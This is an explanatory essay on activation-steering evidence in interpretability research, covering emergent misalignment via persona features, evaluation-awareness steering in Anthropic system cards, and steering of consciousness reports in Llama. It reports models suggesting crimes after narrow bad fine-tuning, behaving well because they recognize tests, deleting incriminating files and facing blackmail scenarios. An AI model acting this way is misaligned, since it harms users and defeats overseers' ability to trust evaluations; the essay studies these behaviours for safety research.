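Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. After OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice, it suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for ways to make money quickly. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) claims that such training strengthens "misaligned persona" features, which represent characters the model learned about in its original training.

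They started with an SAE of 2.1 million features and kept the 1,000 whose average activation on 44 test prompts rose most after the bad training. They then added each feature's decoder direction to every token in the original GPT-4o and selected the ten features that caused the most misalignment. To limit general damage, they adjusted the strength of each edit so that no more than 10% of responses were incoherent.

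The strongest of the ten features fires mainly on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the models trained on bad data. The change in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the study. In some training runs, its activation had risen when only 5% of the data was bad, although the models still scored zero for misalignment.

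Picking the ten best of 1,000 candidates by their effect on 44 prompts probably exaggerates their effect on those prompts. The subtraction results are more convincing because they come from different models. Wang and colleagues also tested steering on a broader set of prompts, where the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors. A sarcasm feature did cause factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehavior matched that of any single feature, so the toxic persona is at most part of the mechanism.

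Subtracting a fixed vector can also push the feature's activation below its level in the original model, before the bad training. A better test would lower the feature only to that level and measure how much misalignment remained. Even then, some of the effect could come from related features, because the ten decoder directions overlap more than random ones do.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applies the same two-way test to small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. It adds persona features to aligned models and subtracts them from misaligned ones, with the same 10% limit on incoherence.

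### Recognizing a test

A safety test is less informative if the model behaves well only because it recognizes the test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) uses steering to investigate this possibility. The researchers subtracted the decoder directions of features that seemed to represent recognition of tests, such as one for fake or suspicious content. They also subtracted contrastive vectors, each the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that mentioned a test and one that didn't.

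One set of scenarios gave the model a chance to misbehave unnoticed. The unedited model usually wrote that it was being tested, and it never misbehaved. All the edits made such statements less common, and some led to misbehavior in a small minority of scenarios. Subtracting ten random SAE features at the same strength reduced them less and caused no misbehavior. On two other sets of tests, the edits had little or no effect on misbehavior.

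Ten random features are a useful but small control. A chosen feature no different from them would still have a one in eleven chance of having the largest effect. The researchers had also tuned the steering strength to maximize visible effects, which may favor the chosen features over the random ones.

Anthropic also examined 1,000 unsteered transcripts from an earlier version of the model. In those where the model didn't mention a test, the features' activations predicted misbehavior slightly better than chance. This is weak evidence, but it concerns the features' ordinary activity, which the steering experiments don't measure.

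The system card includes some rival explanations. The vectors might combine recognition of tests with a tendency to behave well, or steering might have impaired the model's reasoning. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without any of the deliberation that usually accompanies such behavior.

For the Claude Opus 4.6 system card (2026), Anthropic used only contrastive vectors. The control vectors came from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. One of the four test-recognition vectors moderately increased the model's cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions. The other three and the controls had much smaller effects.

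In a separate scenario where the model could use blackmail, it almost never misbehaved, even when steering had nearly eliminated its remarks about being tested. But the output of a tool that translates activations into words still showed frequent signs that the model recognized the test. The model's good behavior under steering is therefore weak evidence that it would behave well if it didn't recognize the test at all.

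Anthropic also suggests that the model may recognize misuse partly by asking whether a request is a test. If so, it would ask the same question in real use. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought this should be fairly easy to check. One way would be to measure how active the representation is when real users attempt misuse. This still matters because Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) reports that the model remarks on being tested significantly more than earlier models did.

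### Reports of experience

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, steered Llama 3.3 70B with features labeled as deception or role-play. They first prompted the model to focus on its own focusing, then asked, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" In each trial, they picked two to four of the features at random and either amplified them by adding positive multiples or suppressed them by adding negative multiples. The model said it was conscious in 96% of the 50 trials with the features suppressed and in 16% of the 50 with them amplified.

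Berg and colleagues found that amplifying these features produced fewer claims of experience. They argue that it should have produced more if the claims were role-play, and suggest that the model may instead be role-playing when it denies having experiences. They say that their findings aren't direct evidence of consciousness.

In support, they report that suppressing the features also made answers more truthful on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The model scored 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. But the paper gives no score for the unedited model, so the difference may come entirely from amplification making answers less truthful.

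A rival explanation is that suppressing the features weakens a trained habit, since companies commonly train models to deny being conscious. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) examined 115 models and concluded that they explicitly deny consciousness but remain drawn to the subject. The paper measures whether a model's statements about itself are consistent and makes no claim about whether they are true.

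Berg and colleagues offer two results against this explanation. Without the self-focus prompt, the model never claimed to be conscious, whether they suppressed the features or amplified them. Suppression alone therefore isn't enough to produce the claims, but suppression and the prompt together could still weaken the model's habit of denying consciousness. They also tested requests for content that models learn to avoid, such as violence, and found no systematic effect, although average toxicity on a five-point scale was 2.05 with the features amplified and 1.00 with them suppressed. A model may also learn to avoid violent content separately from learning to deny consciousness, so one habit could weaken without the other. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out partial unlearning of the denials.

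Steering might also make a model more likely to say yes to any question. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports a control in which researchers steered a model and asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. The unsteered model always said no, but the steered one said yes in up to 12–16% of trials. An effect of that size could not explain the gap between 96% and 16%, but a different edit might have a larger effect. Asking Llama an absurd question under the same edits would have been an easy way to check.

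The edits may also have changed the model's style. With the features suppressed, it gave brief answers such as "Yes. I am here. Now." With them amplified, it gave longer explanations of why a program can't be conscious. The self-focus prompt encourages short statements about the present moment, so a change in style could have changed the answer too.

Comparing suppression with amplification is a partial control, because the two edits are about the same size. But the paper reports no comparison with random features. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable test, which is to steer with many random groups that each contain the same number of features as the chosen group.

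Passing that test would still not confirm the features' labels. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, researchers tried to make a model's refusals depend more on whether it knew the answer. Steering with single features had no effect on this. Ablating 200 selected features had a far larger effect than ablating random sets of 200, but it caused hallucinations instead of improving the model's judgment.

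The most useful missing evidence is whether the deception features are active when the unedited model denies being conscious. If the denials are role-play and the feature labels are right, the features should be active. Goodfire has deprecated the interface that Berg and colleagues used, according to a February 2026 notice on its *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, which makes an exact replication harder.

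### Four claims of increasing strength

A steering result can support claims of quite different strength:

1. **This edit changes the output.** This requires a comparison with the unedited model on the same prompts, with enough samples to rule out chance.
2. **This direction can affect the behavior.** The effect should be larger than that of realistic random edits of the same size. It should also appear on new prompts, while the model remains coherent.
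3. **The feature's ordinary activity contributes to the behavior.** The feature should be active when the unedited model shows the behavior, and changing it within its natural range should change the behavior. A strong clamp isn't enough, because it may work through hidden pathways.
4. **The model is in the state that the label names.** This requires a definition of the state, and evidence that the feature's activity arises when the state should and has the effects the state should have.

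Steering alone can't establish the fourth claim. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and lying are different things. A deception feature might fire because the model is processing a novel about a liar. Campbell's doubt about mental states also applies, since a belief that no evidence could change may not be a belief.

| Case | Claims with good support | What is missing |
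|---|---|---|
| Code errors | The first, on a few prompts; the second is plausible | Success rates, comparison features and a test of the feature's ordinary activity |
| Toxic persona | The first and second, with substantial evidence for the third | A test that returns the feature to its level before the bad training |
| Recognizing tests | The first and second for some tests, with weak evidence for the third | A stronger link between ordinary activations and behavior |
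| Reports of experience | The first; the second is plausible | Random features and activations during ordinary denials |

Evidence for the fourth claim can come from outside steering. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often writes that it is being tested and explains why, which is good evidence that it recognizes tests in a practical sense. This evidence would hold even if the features Anthropic studied had little to do with that recognition. Consciousness is much harder to establish, because there is no agreement on what behavior or internal activity would demonstrate it.

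### When control is enough

Someone who only wants to control a model can reasonably stop at the first claim, because they can judge an edit by its results, as they would any other method. Wang and colleagues, for instance, also removed most of the misalignment by training on a few hundred good examples, which required no theory about features.

This defense applies only to situations like those the engineers have tested. A developer who expects the edit to prevent misbehavior in new situations needs some reason to think it will generalize, and the third claim would provide one. Auditors also need the third claim to determine how much a model's good behavior depends on recognizing tests, because showing that an edit can make the model misbehave doesn't measure that dependence.

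### Agreement among imperfect methods

None of the usual methods proves the third claim, but several can support it together if they fail for different reasons. A feature's activation may correlate with a behavior it doesn't cause, and steering may cause the behavior through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Both methods are less likely to be wrong about the same feature than either is alone.

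Suppose a researcher initially gives the claim a 20% chance of being true. Each of three tests gives a positive result 80% of the time if it is true and 30% of the time if it is false. One positive result raises the probability to 40%. If the tests are independent, three positive results raise it to about 83%:

odds = (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.8 / 0.3)³ ≈ 4.7

But if the tests always succeed or fail together, three positive results provide no more evidence than one, and the probability stays at 40%. Adding and subtracting the same decoder direction are far from independent tests, because both edits also move the activation along any directions that overlap with it.

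The persona study has more varied evidence. The feature becomes more active after training on bad answers, and steering with it changes behavior in both directions. In a separate experiment on reasoning models, OpenAI's researchers found that models rewarded for bad answers sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. That observation doesn't depend on an SAE, but it doesn't identify a particular feature either. Taken together, the results suggest that persona features probably contribute to emergent misalignment, but they don't show how much.

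### Statistical guarantees

Asiaee developed Certified Interventional Fidelity, published in July 2026, to measure the statistical uncertainty in experiments like these. The researcher first specifies a population of prompts, a population of edits, and a score between 0 and 1. The quantity to estimate is

θ = average score over the chosen prompts and edits

If a researcher runs *n* independent trials, a simple confidence interval extends on either side of the observed average by

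√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the accepted chance of error. With 50 trials and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.19. For Berg and colleagues' experiment, the true rate of claiming consciousness would then be at least 77% with the features suppressed and at most 35% with them amplified. Chance is therefore not a serious explanation for the difference.

That interval is valid only if the researcher decides the number of trials in advance. Someone who stops when the results look good needs a wider one. Asiaee's simplest method for repeated checking gives a margin of about 0.35 after 50 trials, and the two ranges still don't overlap. A more efficient method adapts to how much the scores vary. In a test on GPT-2, it took 102 trials to confirm that a circuit restored at least 90% of the model's normal behavior on a task, while the simpler method took 1,875.

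Searching through many features also requires more data, because some will look good by chance. Asiaee's simplest correction divides δ by the number of candidates. For a margin of 0.1, a single feature needs 185 trials, while each of 1,000 candidates needs 530. Researchers can test more of the edits that seem likely to fail, provided they weight the results to match the original population.

The guarantee applies only to the chosen population of edits. Asiaee tested a simplified version of an image classifier by swapping some of its internal values for values from other images. When each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, the simplified version agreed with the original in 98% of tests. When the chance was 50%, they agreed in only 56%. Similarly, a guarantee for clamping a feature at ten times its maximum wouldn't cover clamps within its ordinary range.

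Asiaee distinguishes estimating a causal quantity from establishing that it captures the mechanism of interest, and the method does only the first. It could put reliable limits on how often Llama generates claims to be conscious under a given set of edits in Berg and colleagues' experiment. More trials can't settle whether the edited features represent deception or whether either of Llama's answers is true.
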